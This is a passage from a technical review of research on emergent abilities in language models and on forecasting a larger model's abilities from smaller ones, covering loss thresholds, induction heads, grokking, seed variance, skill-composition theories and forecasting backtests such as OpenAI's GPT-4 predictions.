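*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) tested checkpoints of six models from OPT, Meta's open model family, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. Each prompt included two solved examples. The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six used the same tokenizer and the same 300 billion tokens of training text, but batch sizes and the number of training steps differed.

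The ranking of model sizes depended on the measure on the horizontal axis. For a given amount of computation, smaller models did better than larger ones (except for the very smallest), because a small model can process more text with the same amount of computation. For a given number of tokens, larger models did better. The curves for different sizes largely overlapped only when Xia and colleagues plotted average accuracy against perplexity on held-out text. Models with the same perplexity did about equally well regardless of size, so perplexity predicted performance better than size or computation did.

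Because an average over 74 tasks can hide differences between them, the researchers also looked separately at 12 tasks on which accuracy rose steadily with scale and six on which it jumped. On those six, accuracy climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8. Before that point, the models had been giving increasing probability to both right and wrong answers. Accuracy improved when the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to diverge. This helps to explain why a falling loss is such a poor guide to performance on a particular task, since a model can get better at predicting what people write without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

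When Xia and colleagues used checkpoints to fill the gaps between measurements, performance improved fairly continuously over training, even on the six tasks where it had seemed to jump. They found no abrupt change in anything they examined. However, the curves for individual tasks were noisy, and the researchers accept that it is still hard to predict how a model will learn a specific task.

Xia and colleagues found that models with equal overall perplexity could still differ on unusual text. To find text that small models favour, they generated passages by choosing words to which the 125-million-parameter model gave more probability than the 30-billion-parameter one. The passages were grammatical but odd. For example, one sentence followed "Fortunately" with a complaint about the day. During training, the smallest model got steadily better at predicting these passages, while the larger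 ones eventually got worse.

### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models from scratch on a fixed mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on each one.

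On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. The four were MMLU, a Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues proposed a new definition on this basis, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This differs from the sense used here because it leaves out prediction. They write the score above chance as

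score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. In their data, scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends upwards instead of leaping. A tester with closely spaced checkpoints would have seen the ability while it was still weak, but the flat stretch before the threshold would have given no warning that it was coming.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the threshold came from the metric. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the right answer began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, which in its full form sums the squared errors over all the options (lower is better), began to improve earlier, but they argue that this did not show better knowledge of the answers. Suppose there are four options and each is right equally often. A model that is always certain of the first option scores 0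 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% always scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model's predictions depend on the question. They make a similar objection to the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained with this metric. They estimate that only the largest model beat guessing, but they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

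The findings of Du and colleagues and Xia and colleagues are easier to reconcile than Du and colleagues suggest. Both groups found that models with equal loss perform equally well, and that performance on a difficult task rises steadily once it starts to improve. They disagree mainly about the period before that, when performance is flat. Xia and colleagues emphasise that models were already getting better at predicting the right answers, while Du and colleagues reply that this does not count as progress if the wrong answers are becoming more likely too. Du and colleagues have the better argument if the question is whether a model can do a task.

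Du and colleagues' evidence for the threshold comes from only three training runs, although they trained 28 other models with up to 6 billion parameters. None of those 28 was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, and all stayed close to chance on the four tests, so they support the finding about equal loss but cannot show where the threshold lies. Two outside model families could not show this either, because the largest Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not published the necessary curves for LLaMA. The four tests are two kinds of test, each in two languages, which makes it less surprising that their thresholds matched. Three BIG-bench tasks showed a similar turning point, but in the same three models.

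Du and colleagues warn that losses are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers and training corpora, so a loss of 2.2 is not a suitable general warning level. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 9, close to the value of 8 in the OPT experiment, but the models differed in both respects.

### Why the training data has to stay the same

Some researchers now work on the assumption that models with equal loss have equal ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on it to choose between model designs with little compute. They take it from a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that it held across changes in size, architecture, training settings and even tokenizer, provided that the pretraining data stayed fixed. Lourie and colleagues illustrate the pattern in models with 4 to 268 million parameters on six multiple-choice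 tests. The curve relating loss to performance differed between tests and was sometimes irregular, but on each test, models with the same loss fell near the same point on the curve.

They are clear that the relationship between loss and ability does not hold when the training data changes. For example, two models could both average a loss of 2.0 on a held-out text that is half code and half prose, one with 1.2 on the code and 2.8 on the prose, and the other with 1.6 and 2.4. The first is probably better at programming. If both had trained on the same mixture of data, they would tend to improve on code and prose together, and the average would roughly indicate how good each was at both. It no longer does when the mixtures differ. Shin and colleagues reported in 2022 that, across different corpora, lower perplexity did not always bring better performance from examples in the prompt, though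 Xia and colleagues point out that the study tested only four tasks. Berti and colleagues also conclude that loss can stop predicting ability altogether when the data shifts.

This condition limits how a safety team can use the result. Loss is a reasonable way to compare checkpoints from one run, or a series of small models trained on the data mixture the developer intends to use for a large one. It is a much weaker way to compare successive generations of models, because developers have good reason to change the data when they try to improve a model. It is weaker still for comparing models from different companies. Any claim that abilities have tracked loss across several releases, including OpenAI's, needs evidence that the changes in data did not matter.

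### Two mechanisms inside small networks

In a few small cases, researchers have looked inside the network and found out why an ability appeared suddenly.

An induction head is a mechanism for continuing patterns that occurred earlier in a text. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared and the word "Mr" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". It consists of attention heads, components that transfer information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head in one layer records, at each token's position, which token came before it. A head in a later layer finds positions whose record matches the current token and copies the token it finds there. Because the second step uses the output of the first, the network needs at least two layers.

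Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form in a short window early in training, and that models become much better at using context in the same window. They checked for other causes of the change. The window did not match any scheduled change in the training settings, and the same change occurred in small models trained on a different dataset. The model's errors were also what one would expect if it had started to copy. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, it got worse at predicting a word when the word before it had earlier been followed by something else.

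*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later measured the mechanism directly in small transformers. It defined a head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label in the prompt minus its attention to the incorrect one. Induction strength rose as loss fell abruptly to almost zero. At the end of training, cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, but the same cut did more damage earlier in training. The network had switched from a cruder method to a better one. In such a case, the trend before the jump reflects the old method, so extending it gives little information about how well the new one will perform.

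In these experiments, induction strength explained the jump but gave no advance warning of it. The clearest case of an internal measure changing first comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. After thousands more passes through the data, its performance on the rest improved sharply.

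By taking the finished network apart, they found that it had converted each number into waves of a few frequencies. For inputs a and b, it used trigonometric identities to score each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is 2π/113 times a whole number. This is largest when c is the right remainder, and adding several frequencies together separates the right answer clearly from the others. Nanda and colleagues then went back to the earlier checkpoints and measured how well the network did with everything except these frequencies removed, and how much it suffered when they removed only these. Both measures began to change long before the test score did. The mechanism had been developing gradually while the network still depended on memorised answers, and the score improved once training had eliminated most of the memorisation.

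This result is encouraging for efforts to get early warning from a model's internals, but Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after they had understood the finished network. A tester would need to know an ability's mechanism in advance, perhaps from a model that already had it. The method might therefore help track a known danger in a new training run, but it would not reveal an ability that nobody had seen before. Grokking may also be a poor guide to pretraining, because it happens in networks that have memorised their data, and large language models usually have not fully fitted theirs. Du and colleagues suggest that a large model might still fit some patterns, such as addition, well before the rest of its corpus.

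Theorists have also derived when induction heads will appear. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal in-context learning task. They proved that training moves its parameters within only 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. Within those three, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the input makes it take about four times as long. Few results in this field predict the timing of a sudden change from theory. However, this one applies to a known mechanism in a very simple network, and predicting when a large model will learn to break into computers would require a method that works without either condition.

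### The role of chance

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reported the two groups of outcomes described earlier. In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on numbers of 40 digits. Most runs either did this fairly well or failed almost completely, so the average score depends on the share of runs that succeed and how well those runs do. Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed ones score zero. If the share of successes rises from 30% to 60% between one model size and the next, the average score rises from 24% to 48%, but the median score rises from zero to 80%. In the paper's counting task, scores jumped for some seeds and rose in nearly a straight line for others.

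The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. There was also a real threshold in network size. No run succeeded with too few layers or attention heads, but some runs suddenly did very well once the networks had three layers (or two heads per layer). Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. A comparison with one run per size would tend to miss the first successes and put the threshold too high, which for a dangerous ability would mean underestimating the risk from smaller models. If a tenth of runs at some size acquire an ability, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will show it.

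Chance can also produce misleading declines in accuracy as models grow. In the counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size, although the average among successful runs did not. Some U-shaped curves in the literature might have the same cause, but nobody can check this for models trained only once.

The evidence from larger language models is less direct, because the 80 repeated runs on MMLU questions started from existing models. Zhao and colleagues reset only the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every run of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had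 no failing group at 10%. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores zero is not giving valid answers, and the groups differed mostly in whether the model had relearned the answer format. A tester would notice that failure and could often fix it. The experiment therefore does not show that knowledge of a subject such as chemistry is all or nothing. It also probably does not explain the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models were already scoring 25% before they reached it.

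### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how loss can fall smoothly even though some abilities appear suddenly. It supposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some skills are needed far more often than others in the training text, and a model learns the most frequently needed ones first. A larger model has room for more skills.

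An example shows how sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose that skills are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least used, and that skill k matters for a share 1/(k(k+1)) of all tokens. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Suppose also that the excess loss (the loss above the lowest achievable value) is one unit on every token whose skill the model lacks and zero on the others. After the model has learned the first n skills, the average excess loss is 1/(n+1).

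| Skills learned | Average excess loss | Reduction from learning the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 15 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| 31 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Each skill is still learned in a single step, but by the last row each step is about a thousandth of a unit, too small to see on a loss curve. The total follows a power law, halving each time n + 1 doubles.

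More generally, if the share of tokens that need skill k is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the excess loss after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters N, this gives the term a/N^α in the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The theory also covers data. Suppose a model needs to see a fixed number of examples before it learns a skill. With D training tokens it will learn every skill that is common enough to have supplied that many, and the excess loss then falls as 1/D^β, with

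β = α/(1 + α)

The theory predicts that the exponent for data, β, will be smaller than the exponent for parameters, α. If α is 0.35, β should be about 0.26. The original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues is close to this prediction, with α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, but the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is not, with α at about 0.35 and β at about 0.37. Lourie and colleagues note that estimates of the two exponents are often close to each other, which also counts against the simplest version of the theory. Its defenders could reply that the number of skills may not grow in proportion to parameters, but without that assumption the theory makes a much weaker prediction.

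Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem built from many small tasks, some much more frequent than others. Networks learned the individual tasks abruptly while the total loss followed a power law, as the theory predicts. The researchers also found that in the Pythia language models, loss fell sharply at a particular model size on some tokens and gradually on others. They explain the gradual cases by supposing that several skills contribute to predicting one token. This is plausible, but without a separate way to count the skills a token needs, the theory can fit almost any curve, so a gradual curve cannot refute it.

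If the theory is roughly right, it explains why models trained on the same data should have equal ability at equal loss. The data determines the order in which a model learns skills, and the loss indicates how far through that order it has got. Changing the mixture of data changes the order. However, the results on random seeds suggest that the data cannot entirely fix the order, because models of the same size trained on the same data differed in what they had learned. To forecast a dangerous ability with this theory, a developer would also need to know where the ability falls in the order, which the loss curve alone does not show. For a large model, that means knowing how often the ability is needed across trillions of tokens of training text.

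### Skill composition

Many useful tasks need several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) used this to explain why some abilities appear late. They assumed the scaling law for loss and derived what it implies for combinations of skills, in an argument with four main steps. They did not try to list the skills or describe how a network learns them.

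1. Each piece of text requires a few skills, drawn at random from a long list.
2. A model's failures to understand such texts are in proportion to its excess loss. This is an assumption that connects predicting words to understanding them.
3. Because skills are scattered randomly over texts, the failures cannot all involve a large share of the skills. If few texts fail, the model must be competent at most skills.
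4. Several texts joined together need the skills of all of them, and the model fails on the whole only if it fails on some part.

If a model fails on 10% of single texts, it fails on at most 50% of bundles of five texts. Halving its excess loss lowers its failure rate on single texts to 5%, so it then fails on at most 50% of bundles of ten. The model can therefore combine twice as many skills with the same reliability. With exponents of about 0.3 in the scaling law, halving the excess loss takes ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, which is a hundred times the computation.

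The theory thus predicts that models will learn tasks needing more skills later. Success rates on these tasks can also rise steeply, for the same reason that exact-match scores jump on long answers. If a task needs k skills and a model applies each one correctly and independently with probability s, it succeeds with probability s^k. Raising s from 0.70 to 0.97 increases the success rate from 24% to 89% on a four-skill task, and from 0.3% to 61% on a sixteen-skill task. Partial credit will not smooth the curve if a question needs sixteen skills but has a one-word answer, so a tester would have to measure the skills separately to see gradual improvement.

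Arora and Goyal also note that a list of 1,000 skills contains about 8 trillion different groups of five, so even a huge corpus cannot include several examples of each. They conclude that a model that can handle most of these groups must be combining skills in ways it never saw in training. This would mean that removing every example of a dangerous combination from the training data might not remove the ability, if the model still learned the individual skills.

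Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this in large models with Skill-Mix, in which a model must write a short text on a given topic that displays several randomly chosen language skills, such as metaphor or a particular logical fallacy. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while most of the other models had trouble beyond two or three. This fits the general prediction that more capable models can combine more skills. It does not test the predicted rate of doubling, because the models differed in data and post-training as well as scale. A proper test would count how many skills each size of model could combine within one family trained on a single data mixture.

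In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) define emergent intelligence as what a model approaches as its size, data and training time all grow to infinity, and work out which network designs have such a limit. They conclude that designs like GPT-2 have one but designs like GPT-1 do not. This sense of "emergent" differs from the arrival of particular abilities, and the theory does not predict which task a model will learn next. Shu and colleagues describe the theoretical understanding of emergence as very limited.

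### How far small experiments carry over to frontier systems

The link between loss and ability has the strongest evidence for generalizing to other models, because researchers have found it in several model families and over a wide range of sizes, including a 175-billion-parameter model. But it has exceptions. In Du and colleagues' analysis of LLaMA, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because of how Meta smoothed the published curves. More importantly, the experiments used base models and mostly short or multiple-choice answers, so they provide little evidence about a finished product that has been through extensive reinforcement learning.

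The mechanisms are harder to generalise. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for the role of induction heads only in small models without some of the usual components. In larger models, they showed only that the heads and the improvement appeared together. A large model may also have several ways to do a task that a small network can do in only one, and a measure designed for one of them could miss the rest.

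Small runs can also mislead researchers when they are poorly tuned. Lourie and colleagues found that models with 4 to 34 million parameters are extremely sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but it became clear with 64 and accurate with 256. A badly tuned small model can therefore seem to lack an ability it could have learned, which would make the ability seem to need more scale than it does. Careful tuning solves only part of the problem. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at each size, the fits agreed near the data but diverged when extended to larger models.

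Even with better technique, researchers can run controlled experiments only on abilities that appear in models they have enough compute to train many times. They can do this for addition or exam questions. But the smallest model capable of a long attack on a computer network may be close to the frontier, in which case almost no one could repeat the training. Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter run, small by frontier standards, used 2,048 graphics processors for 20 days, or nearly a million processor-hours. Eighty repetitions, the number Zhao and colleagues used for each of their MMLU mixtures, would take almost 79 million processor-hours.

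## Forecasting trials: predicting a larger model's abilities from smaller ones

To predict what its next frontier model will do, a developer has to extend a trend from smaller models or from the early part of a training run. Researchers check such forecasts with backtests or registered forecasts. In a backtest, they set aside some existing results, fit a formula to the rest and see how well it predicts the results they set aside. A registered forecast is made before anyone has tested the model. Most of the evidence comes from backtests, which are easy to run but make forecasting look more reliable than it is, because researchers can choose the formula after seeing the results and tend to pick tasks that larger models have already learned to do.

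### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known registered forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the curve

L(C) = a·C^b + c

to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Here C is the training computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. OpenAI used no partial results from the run and describes the prediction as highly accurate.

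It also predicted an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the pass rates of smaller models roughly followed

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and the mean is over problems. Suppose the left side is 2 for a small model. Its typical pass rate (the geometric mean) is then e⁻², or about 14%. If k is 0.2, a thousand times as much computation divides the left side by about four, which gives 0.5 and a typical pass rate of 61%.

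OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. These smaller models were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information it had before training started. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very close, and the predictions for the other five were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

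This was a success over a very wide gap in computation. But the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when the pass rate is zero. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. The small models already had some of each ability, so the trial does not show whether anyone could have predicted an ability that they lacked entirely. The mean logarithm also differs from an ordinary score. Pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems have the same mean logarithm as 30% on both, but the ordinary average is 50% for the first pair and 30% for the second.

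OpenAI acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict and gives Hindsight Neglect as an example, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed the earlier decline. It does not mention registering a forecast for that task, so the reversal is not a recorded forecasting failure like the one on the easiest programming problems.

### Extrapolating from scores near zero

Very low scores are difficult to use even when they are not zero. Suppose that three models, trained with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, score 1%, 2% and 4% on a test, and a developer wants to know how a model trained with 10²⁵ will do. A common choice is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 100%. For a score s it assumes that

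log(s/(1 − s)) = u + v·log₁₀ C

so the left side, known as the log-odds, rises by the same amount v with every tenfold increase in computation. The developer estimates u and v from the three scores and extends the line. The table compares the result with what the developer would get from slightly different scores.

| Training operations | Scores as measured | Possible true scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1% | 0.5% |
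| 10²² | 2% | 2% |
| 10²³ | 4% | 7% |
| 10²⁵ (forecast) | 15% | 53% |

The log-odds rise by about 0.71 per tenfold increase in the middle column and 1.35 in the last. At these rates, a further hundredfold increase turns a small difference in low scores into the difference between a model that usually fails and one that succeeds more than half the time.

A test with 100 questions could not distinguish the two cases. A model with a true success rate of 7% will get four or fewer right about one time in six, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% will get at least one right about 39% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the largest model would get about 40 right in one case and 70 in the other, with typical sampling errors of six and eight, so the developer could usually tell the two cases apart. The forecast would still depend on the assumption that the curve is logistic with a ceiling of 100%.

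Another way to measure low success rates is to let the model try each question many times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports pass rates on single HumanEval problems for models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On one hard problem, the pass rate was zero for the three smallest models and 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% for the three largest. With one attempt each, even the largest would almost certainly have failed, and a tester would have missed the thirteenfold improvement. On an easy problem, the rate rose from 36% to 80% across the same three models. The average of the two problems rises by 22 points, and the hard problem contributes less than half a point of that. A forecast based on the average would mostly describe the easy problem, and would fail once the model passed that problem on every attempt.

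This technique needs a quick way to check answers, so it suits short programs, which a computer can run thousands of times, much better than a long attack on a computer network. It also doesn't help with the smallest models here, which never succeeded.

### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the case that the GPT-4 forecasts left out. They asked whether a forecaster who has only models that score no better than chance on a task could tell if the next generation would beat chance. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Their procedure has three steps.

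1. Fine-tune several small models on the task, using different amounts of data.
2. Record how the point at which the ability appears moves as the amount of data changes.
3. Fit a formula to that movement, which they call an emergence law, and use it to estimate where the ability will appear in models that have only a few examples in the prompt.

They backtested the method on four benchmarks on which large open models had already improved suddenly: MMLU, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which tests whether models can recognise grammatical sentences. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation had acquired the ability.

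A fourfold increase in compute is small, since it means only doubling both parameters and data if they grow in equal proportion. The gap between GPT-3's two largest models is much bigger. The method also works only "in some cases", and a developer would need to know in advance which ones. Still, it is the method most directly aimed at emergent capabilities in the sense used here, and a safety team could learn something from it even if the forecast failed. If a small model can do a dangerous task after modest fine-tuning, anyone with the model and suitable data can make it do so, and the team has reason to worry before a larger model exists.

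### Predicting in two stages

Most methods rely on loss, because it is what developers predict best. A forecaster trains a series of small models, fits one curve relating computation to loss and another relating loss to the task score, then chains them together. The expected loss of the planned model comes from the first curve, and the second converts it into a score. Two common choices for the second curve are

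score = a·exp(c·x) + b

where x is perplexity on held-out text, and the logistic form

score = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

where b is the score from guessing, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness (it is negative, because scores rise as loss falls). The constants a, b and c differ between the two formulas.

An error in the first stage can grow in the second. Suppose guessing scores 25%, the ceiling is 90%, L₀ is 2.0 and k is −10. A model with a loss of 2.05 should then score about 50%, and one with a loss of 2.00 about 58%. A 2.5% error in the predicted loss would therefore shift the predicted score by about 8 points, even if the second curve were perfect. In one variation, Bhagia and colleagues replace loss on general text with loss on the task itself, which is closer to the ability being forecast.

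Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often the second curve has a usable shape. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%) of the 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had published results. On the other 28, scores fell, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. The tasks were established tests and had not been chosen for irregular scaling.

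The 39% figure depends on what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues required a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as the exponential above. A task with a sudden rise fails this test even if a better formula could have predicted the rise. Other tasks may have shown no trend because they were too hard for the models or because the models were too similar. In another set of experiments, for example, the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ showed no trend because the models covered only a narrow range of loss. A trend was clearer in Gadre and colleagues' wider range. The figure therefore measures how often a standard method works on standard tests, and better methods might raise it.

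Lourie and colleagues also showed that an apparently minor choice, such as which text is used to measure loss, can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 corpus when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. They then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Three showed different trends in the two studies, and performance on CommonsenseQA scaled cleanly in one but rose and fell in the other. The groups had used different architectures and question formats, and different numbers of answer options for CommonsenseQA. A developer therefore cannot assume that its own models will follow a published curve for a task.

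In their 2026 work on small experiments, Lourie and colleagues suggest a reason for the mixed record. Forecasts of task scores have the same tuning problems as forecasts of loss, and the further training stages and whole set of tests add more of them.

Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, fitted S-shaped curves relating benchmark performance directly to training computation, without using loss, for published models from several developers. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computation, the average error was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of hard BIG-bench tasks, but about 18 points for individual tasks. Some of this difference arises because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. If the errors on two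 dozen tasks were independent, averaging would cut 18 points to under 4, so the actual figure of 6 suggests that the errors are partly correlated. The error on individual tasks matters more for safety, because a developer worried about one dangerous ability needs to forecast that one ability.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

The OPT checkpoints showed that accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation of such scores step by step to find where predictability is lost. It covers five open model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, and a dozen well-known tests.

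Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability the model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write. The tester then divides this by the combined probability of the listed options, and finally marks the model's answer right or wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result for each question followed training computation at each step. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step, but only 40% did at the second. Marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

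An invented question with two options shows what goes wrong. The table gives the probability of each answer in three models of increasing size.

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer's share | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.5% | 67% | Correct |
| Medium | 2% | 3% | 40% | Incorrect |
| Large | 4% | 3% | 57% | Correct |

The probability of the right answer doubles each time, but the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability of the wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong answers may be possible, because the two probabilities tend to change together.

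This limits the earlier advice to use continuous metrics, because switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation. The Brier score is continuous, but the tester calculates it after comparing the options. The effect of comparing options may also help explain why OpenAI could forecast programming problems so well, since a written program is not compared with three listed alternatives.

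Correlation, however, measures predictability only indirectly. Schaeffer and colleagues relied partly on rank correlation, which measures only how consistently larger models do better. A score that rose only slightly at first and then shot up would have a perfect rank correlation with compute, but would still surprise a forecaster. Their results explain why many multiple-choice curves are noisy, but do not address sudden rises on tasks without answer options.

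### Learning from models that others have trained

Most researchers cannot train a series of models, and a developer may have only three to five sizes in one family. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead pooled the scores of 77 public base models, from 21 families and many developers, on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar abilities. It used principal component analysis to look for a few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two others, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

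Each model therefore has a position S on three dimensions of ability. Ruan and colleagues assume that

S ≈ θ·log C + ν

log(E/(1 − E)) ≈ β·S + α

where E is the model's error rate on the harder task that they want to predict. The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same computation. But α and β are the same for every family, so a forecaster can estimate them from all the models together. Suppose for simplicity that there is one dimension and that a model succeeds on some task 5% of the time at S = 0 and 50% at S = 3. If a tenfold increase in computation adds one unit of ability in family A and half a unit in family B, then A needs a thousand times as much computation to make that improvement and B needs a million times as much. On a plot of score against computation the two families look unrelated. Plotted against S, they lie on the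 same curve.

In backtests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would perform. Using only models less capable than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they predicted several abilities that others had called emergent, and found that these followed smooth S-shaped curves. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they made what they describe as a precise prediction of how well GPT-4 would do as an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps). They also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help larger models. Besides these backtests, they registered forecasts by publishing their fitted formulas and promising to check them against future models.

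The GPT-4 prediction in effect used an existing model's performance on easy tasks to forecast its performance on hard ones. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training computation, so its position S had to come from its own scores on the ordinary tests. This approach is useful for a tester with a new model and an expensive evaluation to run, who could use cheap tests to decide how urgent that evaluation is. A developer who has not yet trained the model must first predict S from computation, which adds another source of error.

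Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also used public models, about 7,000 in all, but asked how well the best ones do. For a given amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below. With z as the logarithm of computation, their curve is

q(z) = y₀ + M/(1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

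where y₀ is the floor and M is the distance from the floor to the ceiling. For 10²⁴ operations, they put this near-best score at 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. For safety, the upper end is a sensible thing to estimate, because the person who matters is whoever gets the most out of a model.

In their backtests, they fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, but only at amounts of computation found in both periods. The backtests therefore tested prediction forward in time, but not to larger scales. On average, the share of new models under the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points. If the true share were 96%, for example, 4% of models would beat the supposed limit, twice the intended 2%. A flat line that ignored computation had an error of 3.6 points, so knowing the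 computation helped only moderately by this measure.

On four of the six tests, the curve barely moved from one period to the next. On mathematics it kept rising, so newer models did better than older ones with the same pretraining computation. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training recipe could shift any of the curves. Their method would not predict such a shift, but it would detect one once enough new models existed.

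### Forecasts from the early part of a training run

A developer partway through a large training run has better information than someone who has yet to start. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use the fact that a model can often follow a solution before it can produce one. They feed the model a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record at each token how well it anticipated what came next. They combine these records into a weighted average,

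proxy = Σ wₜ·mₜ / Σ wₜ

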